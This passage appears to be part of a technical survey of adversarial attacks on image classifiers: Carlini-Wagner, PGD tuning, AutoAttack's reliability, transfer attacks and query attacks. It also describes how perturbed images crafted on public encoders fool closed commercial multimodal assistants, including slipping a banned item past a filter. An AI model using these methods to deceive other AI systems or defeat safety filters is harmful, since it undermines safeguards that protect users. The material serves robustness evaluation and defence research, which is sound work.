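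For this linear score, raising c further would not change the ideal answer, but in practice a large c makes the first steps of the search move towards the target class with little weight given to distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, though these higher values led to larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to look for the smallest c that works, running a full optimisation for each value. They also try several random starting points.

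They keep pixel values valid by writing each altered value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. Because tanh(w) lies between −1 and 1, the altered value lies between 0 and 1 for any w. In the example, x₁ = 0.5 corresponds to w = 0 and x₂ = 0.2 to w ≈ −0.69. The search therefore doesn't need clipping, which can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.

The l-infinity norm needs a different penalty because its gradient is nonzero only for the largest entry. In the example, both entries have size 0.08 at the best l-infinity solution. Reducing one leaves the other as the maximum, so the search can alternate between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every entry above a threshold and gradually lower it.

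On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack found changes with an average length of 0.17 when the target was the easiest wrong class, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. Testing with DeepFool alone would therefore have made the network look five times as robust. On ImageNet, their l-infinity attack could produce any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. The l2 and l-infinity attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones.

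### How the settings change the measurement

Most evaluations run PGD with a fixed budget, which requires choosing a loss, a step size and a number of restarts. A poor choice of any of these can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is an imperfect measure of whether a network's answer is wrong. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.35 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The loss is 1.05, but the answer is right. If the correct class has 0.45 and a single rival has 0.55, the loss is only 0.80, but the answer is wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would rank the first outcome above the second.

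Cross-entropy can also go flat. If the example classifier multiplied its score by 1,000, its answers would stay the same, but the cat's score would be 400 and the probability of "dog" about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic, that probability rounds to zero, so the gradient is also zero. A sign step then leaves the picture unchanged, and the classifier looks perfectly robust. The margin between the logits still has slopes of 2,000 and −3,000, so its gradient points the same way as before.

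Something similar happened with defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened probabilities of another network. In Carlini and Wagner's test, distillation made the logits about a hundred times larger. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every picture. They also tested a margin formula on an ordinary MNIST network with randomly chosen target classes. It found an adversarial example for 44% of pictures when applied to probabilities and for 100% when applied to logits.

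The step size has to suit the number of steps. Seven steps of 0.01 move the example input by only 0.07 in each value, so the score stops at 0.05 and the attack fails even though the budget of 0.1 is large enough. If the steps are very large, each one moves a network's input across the permitted region, and the search never settles on a good point.

Restarts help when the loss has several peaks and only some of them lie across the decision boundary. If one run has a 10% chance of finding an error, twenty independent runs have an 88% chance. Mądry and colleagues reported results for one MNIST network attacked with a fixed perturbation budget. From one starting point, the attack reduced accuracy to 93.2% after 40 steps and 91.8% after 100. With 20 starting points, accuracy fell to 90.4% after 40 steps from each and 89.3% after 100.

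### AutoAttack

A researcher who tests their own defence has little incentive to keep tuning an attack until the defence breaks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that needs no tuning. They first changed PGD to set its step size automatically, and called the result Auto-PGD, or APGD. It starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at fixed points, such as after 22, 41 and 57 steps in a run of 100. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best point so far.

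They also proposed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 4 and 1, the DLR loss is −1/4. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes nothing, so the trick that blinds cross-entropy has no effect. The formula needs at least three classes, so it cannot be applied to the cat-and-dog example.

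Across 43 defended models, changing the loss reduced robust accuracy more than changing the step rule did. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. Switching APGD to the DLR loss reduced it to 48.53%.

AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy, aiming for any wrong class.
- APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, run once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
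- FAB, a minimum-change attack that repeatedly linearises the boundary between two classes, much as DeepFool does.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's scores and no gradients.

A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein call the attacks "parameter-free" because they fixed the internal settings once for all datasets, models and norms. Although any wrong answer will do, targeted attacks are useful because nine searches with different goals explore more than a single search that follows the nearest rival class. On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class. For one defence, the targeted DLR attack lowered robust accuracy to 35.93%, compared with 48.41% for the untargeted version with five restarts.

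Croce and Hein re-tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one. For that model, its figure was 0.03 percentage points higher than the result of a PGD attack with 180 restarts, which needed much more computation. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The comparison is inexact because some papers had used only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few of the models. That could explain a difference of a point or two, but not a difference of 30 points.

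Four of the CIFAR-10 models show why the ensemble needs different kinds of attack. They are the networks of Mądry and colleagues and of Matan Atzmon and colleagues, one that Tianyu Pang and colleagues trained with a modified loss, and the k-winners-take-all network of Chang Xiao and colleagues, in which each layer passes on only its largest values. All figures are percentages at a budget of about 8/255.

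| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 31.40 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 52.40 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

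Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD holds up fairly well for their own network, which lost only three points of accuracy, but it fails badly as a general rule. On Pang and colleagues' network, an attack that followed the gradient of cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while an attack that used a different loss reduced it to zero.

The re-test also changed the ranking of defences. One CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, well below that of Mądry and colleagues' older network. Nearly all of the most robust models used some form of adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples crafted against it.

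### Where AutoAttack is unreliable

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. In their tests, it reduced the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' network to 18.50%. That network's output changes in sudden jumps, which makes gradients a poor guide, so AutoAttack relied mostly on Square Attack, which does not use gradients. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures.

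Randomised defences are a bigger problem, because the model can give different answers for the same picture on different runs. For these, Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 random draws (Expectation over Transformation, or EOT). They left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random shift can undo them. The accuracy they measured was lower than reported for all nine randomised models they tested, and more than 10 points lower for seven of them. They concluded that AutoAttack was suitable for randomised defences too.

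Later work disputes that conclusion. A new figure can be lower than a weak evaluation's and still be inaccurate. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) tested networks that apply random transformations to each picture. It found that AutoAttack in its standard mode, with gradients averaged over ten draws, did much worse than a simpler attack with EOT. The choice of mode matters because AutoAttack also has a "Rand" version meant for randomised models. But *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced the DiffPure defence, reports that the standard version was stronger in a few cases.

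DiffPure, a purification defence, adds noise to a picture and uses a generative model to remove the noise before classification. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD with EOT generally succeeded more often than AutoAttack against such defences, and that the gap widened as the defence added more noise. In l2 tests on DiffPure with averaged gradients, *ADBM* (2024) reports robust accuracy of 60.8% under PGD with EOT, 63.9% under AutoAttack, 74.8% under Carlini-Wagner and 78.3% under DeepFool. The two older attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, were the least successful despite having 1,000 steps each.

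Two papers explain AutoAttack's weakness here differently. *ADBM* suggests that randomness disrupts APGD's rule for adjusting the step size. The rule depends on whether the loss rose, and with a random defence the loss can fall after a good step because of an unlucky draw. The attack would then shrink its steps too soon. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes the weakness to a flaw in the part of the published code that selects which altered picture to keep. In its tests, AutoAttack with the flaw corrected gave results similar to those of PGD with EOT. This second explanation is better supported, because the correction removed most of the gap, leaving little that the step-size rule could have caused.

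The choice of attack can change which defence appears stronger. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) found that adversarial training did better than purification under PGD with EOT, but worse under AutoAttack. Each attack is relatively weak against the defence that did better under it. Plain PGD misses errors that AutoAttack finds in adversarially trained networks, and AutoAttack misses errors in purified ones. A fairer comparison would run both attacks on both defences and report the lower accuracy for each defence.

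### Standard evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Some newer work uses both attacks. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) tests its defence with AutoAttack and with 200 steps of PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 draws at each step. The PGD attack therefore takes 4,000 gradient computations per picture, which helps explain why many earlier papers ran less demanding attacks.

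AutoAttack remains the default attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench also lists the best-known accuracy for each model next to AutoAttack's figure. A result from a stronger attack can therefore correct an entry. The 2022 paper also introduces AutoAE, which selects the attacks in an ensemble automatically, whereas Croce and Hein chose those in AutoAttack by hand.

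Recent research has paid more attention to the quality of the attacks. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks, in over 800 configurations, and gave each the same maximum number of passes through the model. It scored them by how close they came to the smallest possible change, and only a very few did consistently well. Nobody knows the true smallest change for a large network, so such a score has to use the smallest change that any attack has found. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue for such a benchmark because many published tests compare attacks on different models, with unequal amounts of computation and unchecked code. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of PGD, still describes robustness figures as particularly sensitive to configuration and implementation.

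There is also evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of some deterministic defences. The margin loss is a difference between two logits, and if the gradient of one is much larger than that of the other, it can pull the search in a poor direction even though neither gradient has vanished. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with an automated testing tool, calls this problem "imbalanced gradients". It reports that Margin Decomposition, an attack designed for this problem, outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, but it reports the result second-hand and does not give the size of the differences.

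## Transfer attacks: crafting on one model to fool another

An attacker who cannot compute the target model's gradients may still be able to compute those of another model, called a surrogate. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts an adversarial example on the surrogate, usually with a variant of projected gradient descent, and submits it to the target. The attack succeeds if the example also fools the target.

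The two-number classifier from the previous section can act as the surrogate. It computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ and outputs "cat" when the score is positive. Suppose the hidden target uses the same rule but computes 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.25. Both classify (0.5, 0.2) as "cat". A fast gradient sign step of 0.1 on the surrogate gives (0.4, 0.3), which lowers the target's score from 0.35 to −0.05, so both models now output "dog". A step of 0.08, the smallest that reaches the surrogate's boundary, would leave the target's score at 0.03, and the attack would fail. Minimum-change attacks such as DeepFool are therefore poorly suited to transfer. Attackers usually use the largest change allowed, or aim for a confident error on the surrogate, as Carlini and Wagner did by raising κ.

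If the target instead computed 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.05, the same step of 0.1 would not change its score, because the fall in x₁ and the rise in x₂ would cancel. Transfer depends on how closely the signs of the two models' slopes agree.

The surrogate and the target don't have to agree very closely. Suppose the earlier linear classifier, with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, gives a cat picture a score of 0.5. A change of 8/255 per value, aligned with the classifier's own weights, lowers the score by 0.96. If the attacker uses a surrogate's weights instead, the score falls by 0.96 × (2*a* − 1), where *a* is the share of weights whose signs match the target's. The attack then succeeds if more than about 76% of the signs match, or 63% if the budget is 16/255. For a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels with weights of the same size, about 50.5% is enough even at 8/255.

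### Where the surrogate comes from

The simplest surrogate is a model the attacker trains on data similar to the target's training data. The attacker needs a labelled dataset for the same task but no access to the target before the attack.

An attacker without such a dataset can have the target label one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, started with a small set of pictures, asked the target for their labels and trained a surrogate on the answers. They then used the surrogate's gradients to move each picture in the direction in which the surrogate's output for its label changed fastest, and had the target label the new pictures. Each round doubles the set, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker learns more about where the target's boundaries lie from these pictures than from random ones. An online image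 classifier run by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they crafted. The surrogate can have a different internal structure from the target. Against models hosted by Amazon and Google, they used plain logistic regression as the surrogate and reported misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. These were small classification tasks, for which an attacker can learn most of what the target does from a modest number of labels.

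The third source is models that other people have published. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) crafted each picture on several public ImageNet networks at once, then tested the pictures on a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. This is now the usual way to attack large commercial models, since few attackers could train a comparable model.

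### Keeping the change from fitting one surrogate

A long search on one surrogate can exploit quirks that the target does not share. The main methods for improving transfer are all designed to separate the part of the gradient that other models would share from the part specific to the surrogate.

Momentum does this over time. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running total of past gradients,

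mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁,

and step in the direction of the sign of m instead of the sign of the latest gradient. The number μ sets how much of the past to keep. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value consists of a steady 0.1 and a quirk that alternates between +0.3 and −0.3 as the picture changes. The attacker observes 0.4, −0.2, 0.4, −0.2. Plain sign steps go up, down, up and down, and end where they began. With μ = 1, and ignoring the division by the gradient's size, the running total is 0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, so all four steps go up.

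Momentum can greatly increase how often a transfer attack succeeds. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attacked commercial multimodal models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. On three of these models, their attack succeeded 60.0% of the time with momentum and 38.0% without it.

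Random input changes do something similar across versions of the picture. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, randomly resize and pad the picture before computing a gradient, so a pattern that fools the surrogate only at one exact position or size gets little reinforcement from one step to the next. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, vary brightness and colour balance. At each step they make five copies, from a quarter of the original brightness to four times as bright, scale the red, green and blue channels of each by random amounts, and average the gradients. This raised their success rate on six commercial models from 67.5% to 85.5%. Both figures come from 100 pairs of pictures that happened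 to be easy. All three attacks they tested on both these pairs and the full set of 1,000 did about ten points better on the 100, so the improvement is more informative than the success rates themselves.

An ensemble attack averages over several surrogate models. If the quirks of five surrogates were independent, adding their gradients would multiply the shared part by five but the quirks only by about √5. When Yuan and colleagues used one encoder instead of three, their attack's average success rate on three commercial models fell from 57.4% to 14.3%. This test doesn't fully isolate the effect of using more encoders, because it also removed the largest of the three.

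Similar models probably share quirks, so the variety of models used to craft an attack should matter as well as their number. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, started with M-Attack, an older attack that used three closely related encoders, and added two that other researchers had trained by different methods. Its average success rate on six open multimodal models rose from 56.3% to 68.1%. The largest gain, 23 points, was on InternVL3-78B, which belongs to the same family as one of the added encoders. That relationship may explain the gain, although the success rate on InternVL3.5-14B, another member of the wider family, rose by only 7.5 points.

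How the attacker weights the surrogates seems to matter less. Jia and colleagues give more weight to an encoder when its agreement with the attacker's goal has recently improved, and report 85.5%, against 80.0% for equal weights and 81.7% for random weights. The test used 100 pairs, and random weights beat equal ones by nearly two points, so the 5.5-point gain is not strong evidence for the weighting rule.

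### Why a chosen wrong answer is harder to transfer

A targeted attack has to put one particular class in first place, and the two models may disagree about which class gains.

Suppose both models give a picture scores of 5 for "dog", 3 for "plane" and 2 for "ship", and the attacker wants "ship". On the surrogate, the crafted change lowers "dog" to 2 and raises "ship" to 5. On the target model, it lowers "dog" to 2.5 but raises "ship" only to 2.5, so "plane" comes first with 3 and the attack transfers only as an untargeted one.

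On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples crafted on one network often fooled another, but targeted ones almost never made the second network predict the chosen label. Crafting examples on an ensemble of networks made some targeted transfer possible. Targeted transfer remains difficult with multimodal models. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on six commercial models, four older targeted attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

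### Why adversarial examples transfer at all

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why attacks transfer. The first follows from the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that networks learn fragile but predictive patterns from their training data. Two networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same patterns, so a change that reverses such a pattern will fool both. Their relabelling experiment supports this, because a new network could learn real classes from changes crafted on another network. Among the several architectures they compared, those that learned most from such data were also fooled most often by transferred examples. There would be little reason to expect this correlation if transfer depended only on accidents of individual networks.

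The account may hold less well for very small changes, which Crawford and colleagues found often exploit quirks of a single network. The success rate of Yuan and colleagues' attack also rises steeply with the size of the change allowed, averaging 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. However, this would happen under any account of transfer, since a larger change can make up for poorer agreement between the models.

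A second, geometric explanation is that different models place their decision boundaries in similar positions. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured distances along chosen directions and found that two models' boundaries were usually closer to each other than to the input. A step that passes one boundary by a reasonable margin will therefore usually cross the other. They also built a dataset on which two kinds of accurate model could each be fooled, but adversarial examples did not transfer between them, so vulnerability does not guarantee transfer.

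Liu and colleagues reported that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to one another, although the boundaries were well aligned. The linear example shows how both can be true. When two lists of signs match for 50.5% of the values, their cosine similarity is only 0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Over 150,000 values, even this slight alignment is enough to change the answer.

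The geometric account describes the agreement between models more than it explains it. The models' boundaries may be similar because the models share features. The two accounts predict different results only when models reach similar boundaries from dissimilar data, or learn the same patterns but combine them differently.

The third account concerns which surrogates are useful. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) related transfer to three quantities: how sensitive the target is to small changes, how well the two models' gradients align, and how much the surrogate's loss varies around the input. Simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates, whose loss is smoother, tended to produce examples that transferred better. A rough loss surface has many local peaks, and the attacker may climb one that the target's surface lacks.

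If the smoothness account is right, smoothing the surrogate's gradient should help. Yuan and colleagues split each gradient into coarse and fine patterns across the picture and weaken the fine ones. With their preferred strength of smoothing, average success on six models was 69.0%, compared with 62.8% without smoothing. But slightly weaker or stronger smoothing removed most of the gain, and much stronger smoothing lowered success to 53.5%. On the 1,000 pairs of the main test, smoothing raised success by 5.5 points on GPT-5.4 and 4.1 on Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it by 2.3 on Gemini 3 Flash. These results only modestly support the smoothness account, and smoothing a gradient after computing it is not the same as using a smoother model.

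Jia and colleagues offer a theorem on a narrower question about transfer. They assume that the surrogate and target agree, in that changes which match corresponding parts of two pictures on the surrogate also help on the target, while other matches hurt. From this they derive that an attack which finds the corresponding parts will transfer better than one which matches every part with every other.

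### Attacking closed multimodal models

Commercial multimodal models are closed, so customers can send a picture and a prompt and receive text, but can't see weights, gradients or class scores. Before the language model can describe a picture, an image encoder has to turn it into lists of numbers, called features. The encoders inside commercial systems are secret, but many others are public. The most common surrogates are versions of CLIP, a family of encoders trained to match pictures with their captions.

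The attacker chooses a source picture to alter and a target picture whose content the model should report. There is no list of classes, so the attacker matches features instead:

minimise Σₘ wₘ · (1 − cos(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_target))) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where fₘ is the m-th surrogate encoder, wₘ its weight and cos the cosine similarity. To a person, the result should still look like the source, but the encoders give it features like those of the target picture. The attacker hopes that the hidden encoder will too, so that the language model describes the wrong scene.

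An encoder produces one feature vector for the whole picture and others for small patches of it. Recent attacks get much of their strength from using more than the overall vector. Jia and colleagues sort the patch vectors of each picture into ten groups and pair the groups that are most alike, giving less weight to those without a good partner. Without this step, their success rate fell from 85.5% to 69.2%. Wang and colleagues match vectors from the encoders' intermediate layers as well as the last one, and start with a coarse version of the target picture before adding detail. Without the intermediate layers, their success rate fell by 18.6 points. Their attack took about 109 seconds per picture on one data-centre graphics processor, so computing time is not much of an obstacle.

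In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested their attack on five recent commercial models. It succeeded on 55.7% of pairs for GPT-5.6 Luna, 59.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 61.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, an average of 66.7%. The researchers had chosen settings such as the number of patch groups using success rates on six earlier commercial models, which is some feedback that a pure transfer attack should not have. They did not use the five newer models to choose these settings, so the 66.7% is a fairer test than the 75.0% they report for the earlier six.

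Yuan and colleagues ran a largely similar experiment. Under their main criterion, their best attack succeeded on 44.5% to 76.8% of pairs, depending on the commercial model. When they re-scored the same outputs more strictly, requiring a similarity of 0.9 between descriptions, the rates were only 3.3% to 15.0%.

| | Jia and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 16/255, l-infinity | 16/255, l-infinity |
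| Source pictures | 1,000 from a 2017 attack competition | 1,000 from the same competition |
| Target pictures | random photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection | random photographs from MSCOCO |
| Surrogates | three CLIP encoders and two of other kinds | three CLIP encoders |
| Prompt | describe the picture in at most 25 words | describe the picture |
| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Main criterion | score of at least 0.5 | score above 0.5 |
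| Success on closed models | 55.7% to 81.2% | 44.5% to 76.8% |

Both papers tested their attacks on GPT-5.4, where the first reached 67.2% and the second 44.5%. The extra surrogates may account for part of this gap. For an older attack, M-Attack-v2, the two papers and Wang and colleagues report 38.3%, 37.9% and 36.9% on the same model, so such measurements seem fairly reproducible.

The budget is twice the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so the changes may be visible. Wang and colleagues, who use the same budget, report a structural similarity of 0.73 between altered and original pictures, where 1 means identical. By Yuan and colleagues' figures, halving the budget would roughly halve the success rate.

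Extra reasoning does not seem to help the models. When Yuan and colleagues switched on the reasoning modes of three of them, the attack's success rate rose from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, fell from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and hardly changed on Gemini 3 Flash. They suggest that the encoder loses information when it processes the picture, before reasoning begins, and that reasoning cannot recover it.

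An attacker may also combine transfer with a few queries to the target. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) cover parts of the source picture, record how a multimodal model's description changes, and concentrate the perturbation where the description is most sensitive. They compute all gradients on surrogates. They report success rates on commercial models of up to 93% when an open model supplied the descriptions and up to 97% when the target did. These are best cases, so they are not comparable with an average of 66.7%, but they suggest that querying the target may add little when the surrogates are good.

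### What counts as success

A targeted attack on an ordinary classifier succeeds if the classifier returns the target label. If the model produces free text, judging success means deciding whether its description matches the target. In these experiments, the attacked model describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1.

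The judge's instructions define a score of 0.5 to 0.7 as "same subject" but with a different perspective or missing details, 0.8 to 0.9 as highly related descriptions of the same subject, and 1.0 as nearly identical in meaning. An attack therefore has to make the model report roughly the right kind of thing to score 0.5, and give a description that is almost a paraphrase to score 0.9.

Yuan et al. and Wang et al. both scored their attacks at several thresholds. For each paper, the table gives the average reported success rate over six commercial models, excluding reasoning modes. The two sets of models only partly overlap.

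| Similarity threshold | Yuan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85.2% | – |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 75.1% |
| 0.6 | – | 57.0% |
| 0.7 | 42.4% | 47.9% |
| 0.8 | – | 30.5% |
| 0.9 | 6.8% | 9.6% |

The same altered pictures can thus support a claim of 85% or 7%, depending on the threshold. Even raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered Wang and colleagues' result by 18 points, which means that many scores lie close to the usual threshold. The difference between "at least 0.5" and "above 0.5" could therefore matter, especially if the judge tends to answer in round tenths. The average similarity score avoids this problem because it has no threshold. It was 0.54 for Jia and colleagues' five models and 0.51 for Yuan and colleagues' six, a much smaller gap than the one between 66.7% and 3–15%.

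A strict threshold may count some successful attacks as failures, because even two descriptions of the same unaltered photograph may score below 0.9, particularly if the prompt doesn't limit their length. Interpreting a rate of 7% requires knowing how often two descriptions of the target picture itself would pass.

Lenient thresholds have the opposite problem, since they may let unrelated pictures pass. In Yuan and colleagues' results for the open model Gemma 3 27B, AttackVLM, an old attack that almost never worked on any other model, succeeded on 16% of pairs at a threshold of 0.5 and on 54% at 0.3. At 0.9 it reached 10%, slightly more than their own attack. It seems more plausible that something about Gemma's descriptions led the judge to rate unrelated pairs as similar than that the weakest attacks became effective on this one model. Scoring the unaltered source pictures against the targets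 would show how much of each success rate is due to the judge.

Yuan and colleagues also ran a cruder check, in which GPT-4o extracted up to three nouns from the description of each target picture and the researchers counted how many appeared in the description of the altered picture. At least one noun appeared for 73% of pairs on GPT-5.4, 83% on Gemini 3 Flash and 92% on Claude Opus 4.6. All of them appeared for only 20%, 21% and 28%. A single common noun such as "person" could match by chance, but the pattern agrees with the similarity scores. The attack often conveys something of the target scene and much less often all of its main subjects.

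The judge compares the description only with the target and is instructed not to penalise extra information that does not contradict it, so a model that mentions both the real scene and the planted one may count as fooled. A model that describes neither scene counts as having resisted, although it has misread the picture. The share of pictures that the models get wrong could therefore be considerably higher than the reported rates.

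The right criterion depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker trying to get a photograph of a banned item past a filter may only need the model to report a harmless subject, in which case a score of 0.5 is a reasonable test. An attacker who wants the model to misread the number on a road sign needs one exact detail. Even a score of 0.9 might not establish that, because the judge is instructed to ignore fine-grained details.

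## Query attacks: learning from the model's answers

An attacker who can submit pictures to the target doesn't need a surrogate. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target an altered picture, uses the answer to choose the next alteration, and repeats this until the target makes the mistake the attacker wants. Papernot and colleagues also queried their target, but only to train a surrogate.

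Score-based attacks use the scores or probabilities that the target returns, while decision-based attacks use only its label, which makes the search much harder.

### Estimating the gradient one value at a time

An attacker who sees the scores can compute the loss for any picture, and can therefore measure its slopes. Adding a small amount h to pixel value i changes the loss by about h times the slope gᵢ, plus a smaller term for the curvature cᵢ. Subtracting h does the opposite, except that the curvature term keeps its sign:

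L(x + h·eᵢ) ≈ L(x) + h·gᵢ + ½h²·cᵢ

L(x − h·eᵢ) ≈ L(x) − h·gᵢ + ½h²·cᵢ

Here eᵢ stands for a change to value i alone. The difference between the two lines is 2h·gᵢ, which gives the finite-difference estimate:

gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h.

For the classifier that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, with input (0.5, 0.2) and h = 0.01, moving x₁ up and down by h gives scores of 0.42 and 0.38, so the slope is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2. Moving x₂ the same way gives 0.37 and 0.43, so its slope is −3, and the attacker has recovered the whole gradient with four queries.

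Estimating the gradient takes two queries per pixel value. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, and ten steps of PGD would take about three million. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 536,406 queries per gradient for a network with slightly larger inputs, at tens of milliseconds per query. Its attack estimates the slopes for a small batch of pixel values instead of the full gradient, updates those values at once and moves on to another batch, starting with the pixels that seem to matter most.

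### Random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change every pixel value at once instead. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), estimates the gradient as

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σⱼ [F(x + σuⱼ) − F(x − σuⱼ)] · uⱼ,

where F is the probability of the class the attacker wants, σ is a small step, and each of the n directions uⱼ is a list of random numbers, one per pixel value. Each pair of queries measures the slope along one direction, and the estimate adds up the directions weighted by their slopes.

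In the two-number example, the score has a slope of −1 along (1, 1) and 5 along (1, −1). Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (−1, −1) and (5, −5), and their average is (2, −3), the true gradient.

A few dozen directions cannot recover a gradient with 268,203 entries. The estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient would typically be only about 0.01. But as with transfer between models, even this slight agreement adds up over so many entries, and the attacker draws new directions at every step.

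Ilyas and colleagues gave each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures a random target class and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.05, or about 13/255. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the pictures with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to estimate one full gradient by finite differences.

Many services return less than a full list of probabilities. For the case where the attacker sees only the top label and its score, Ilyas and colleagues started from a picture of the target class and moved it step by step towards the original, keeping the target class in first place. This succeeded on 93.6% of pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries. They used the same approach on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service whose scores are not probabilities and whose full list of labels is secret. The service returned the label "dog" for a picture that looked like a group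 of skiers, although this attack used a larger budget of 0.1.

### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) makes a random change to the input and keeps it only if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class shrinks. Checking each change takes one query, and the attack doesn't estimate a gradient.

The l-infinity version first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by the full budget ε. It then picks a square at a random position and resets the change inside it to +ε or −ε, with one sign per colour. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, starting at 50 pixels wide for a 224 × 224 picture.

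Squares work well because many image networks start by passing small square filters over the picture. A square block of changed pixels completely fills more of these filters than the same number of pixels arranged any other way. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels.

In untargeted attacks with a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of pictures for Inception-v3 and on none for ResNet-50 or VGG-16. The median attack on VGG-16 took one query, so the stripes alone fooled that network on at least half the pictures. On Inception-v3, Square Attack averaged 197 queries, compared with 957 for Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients.

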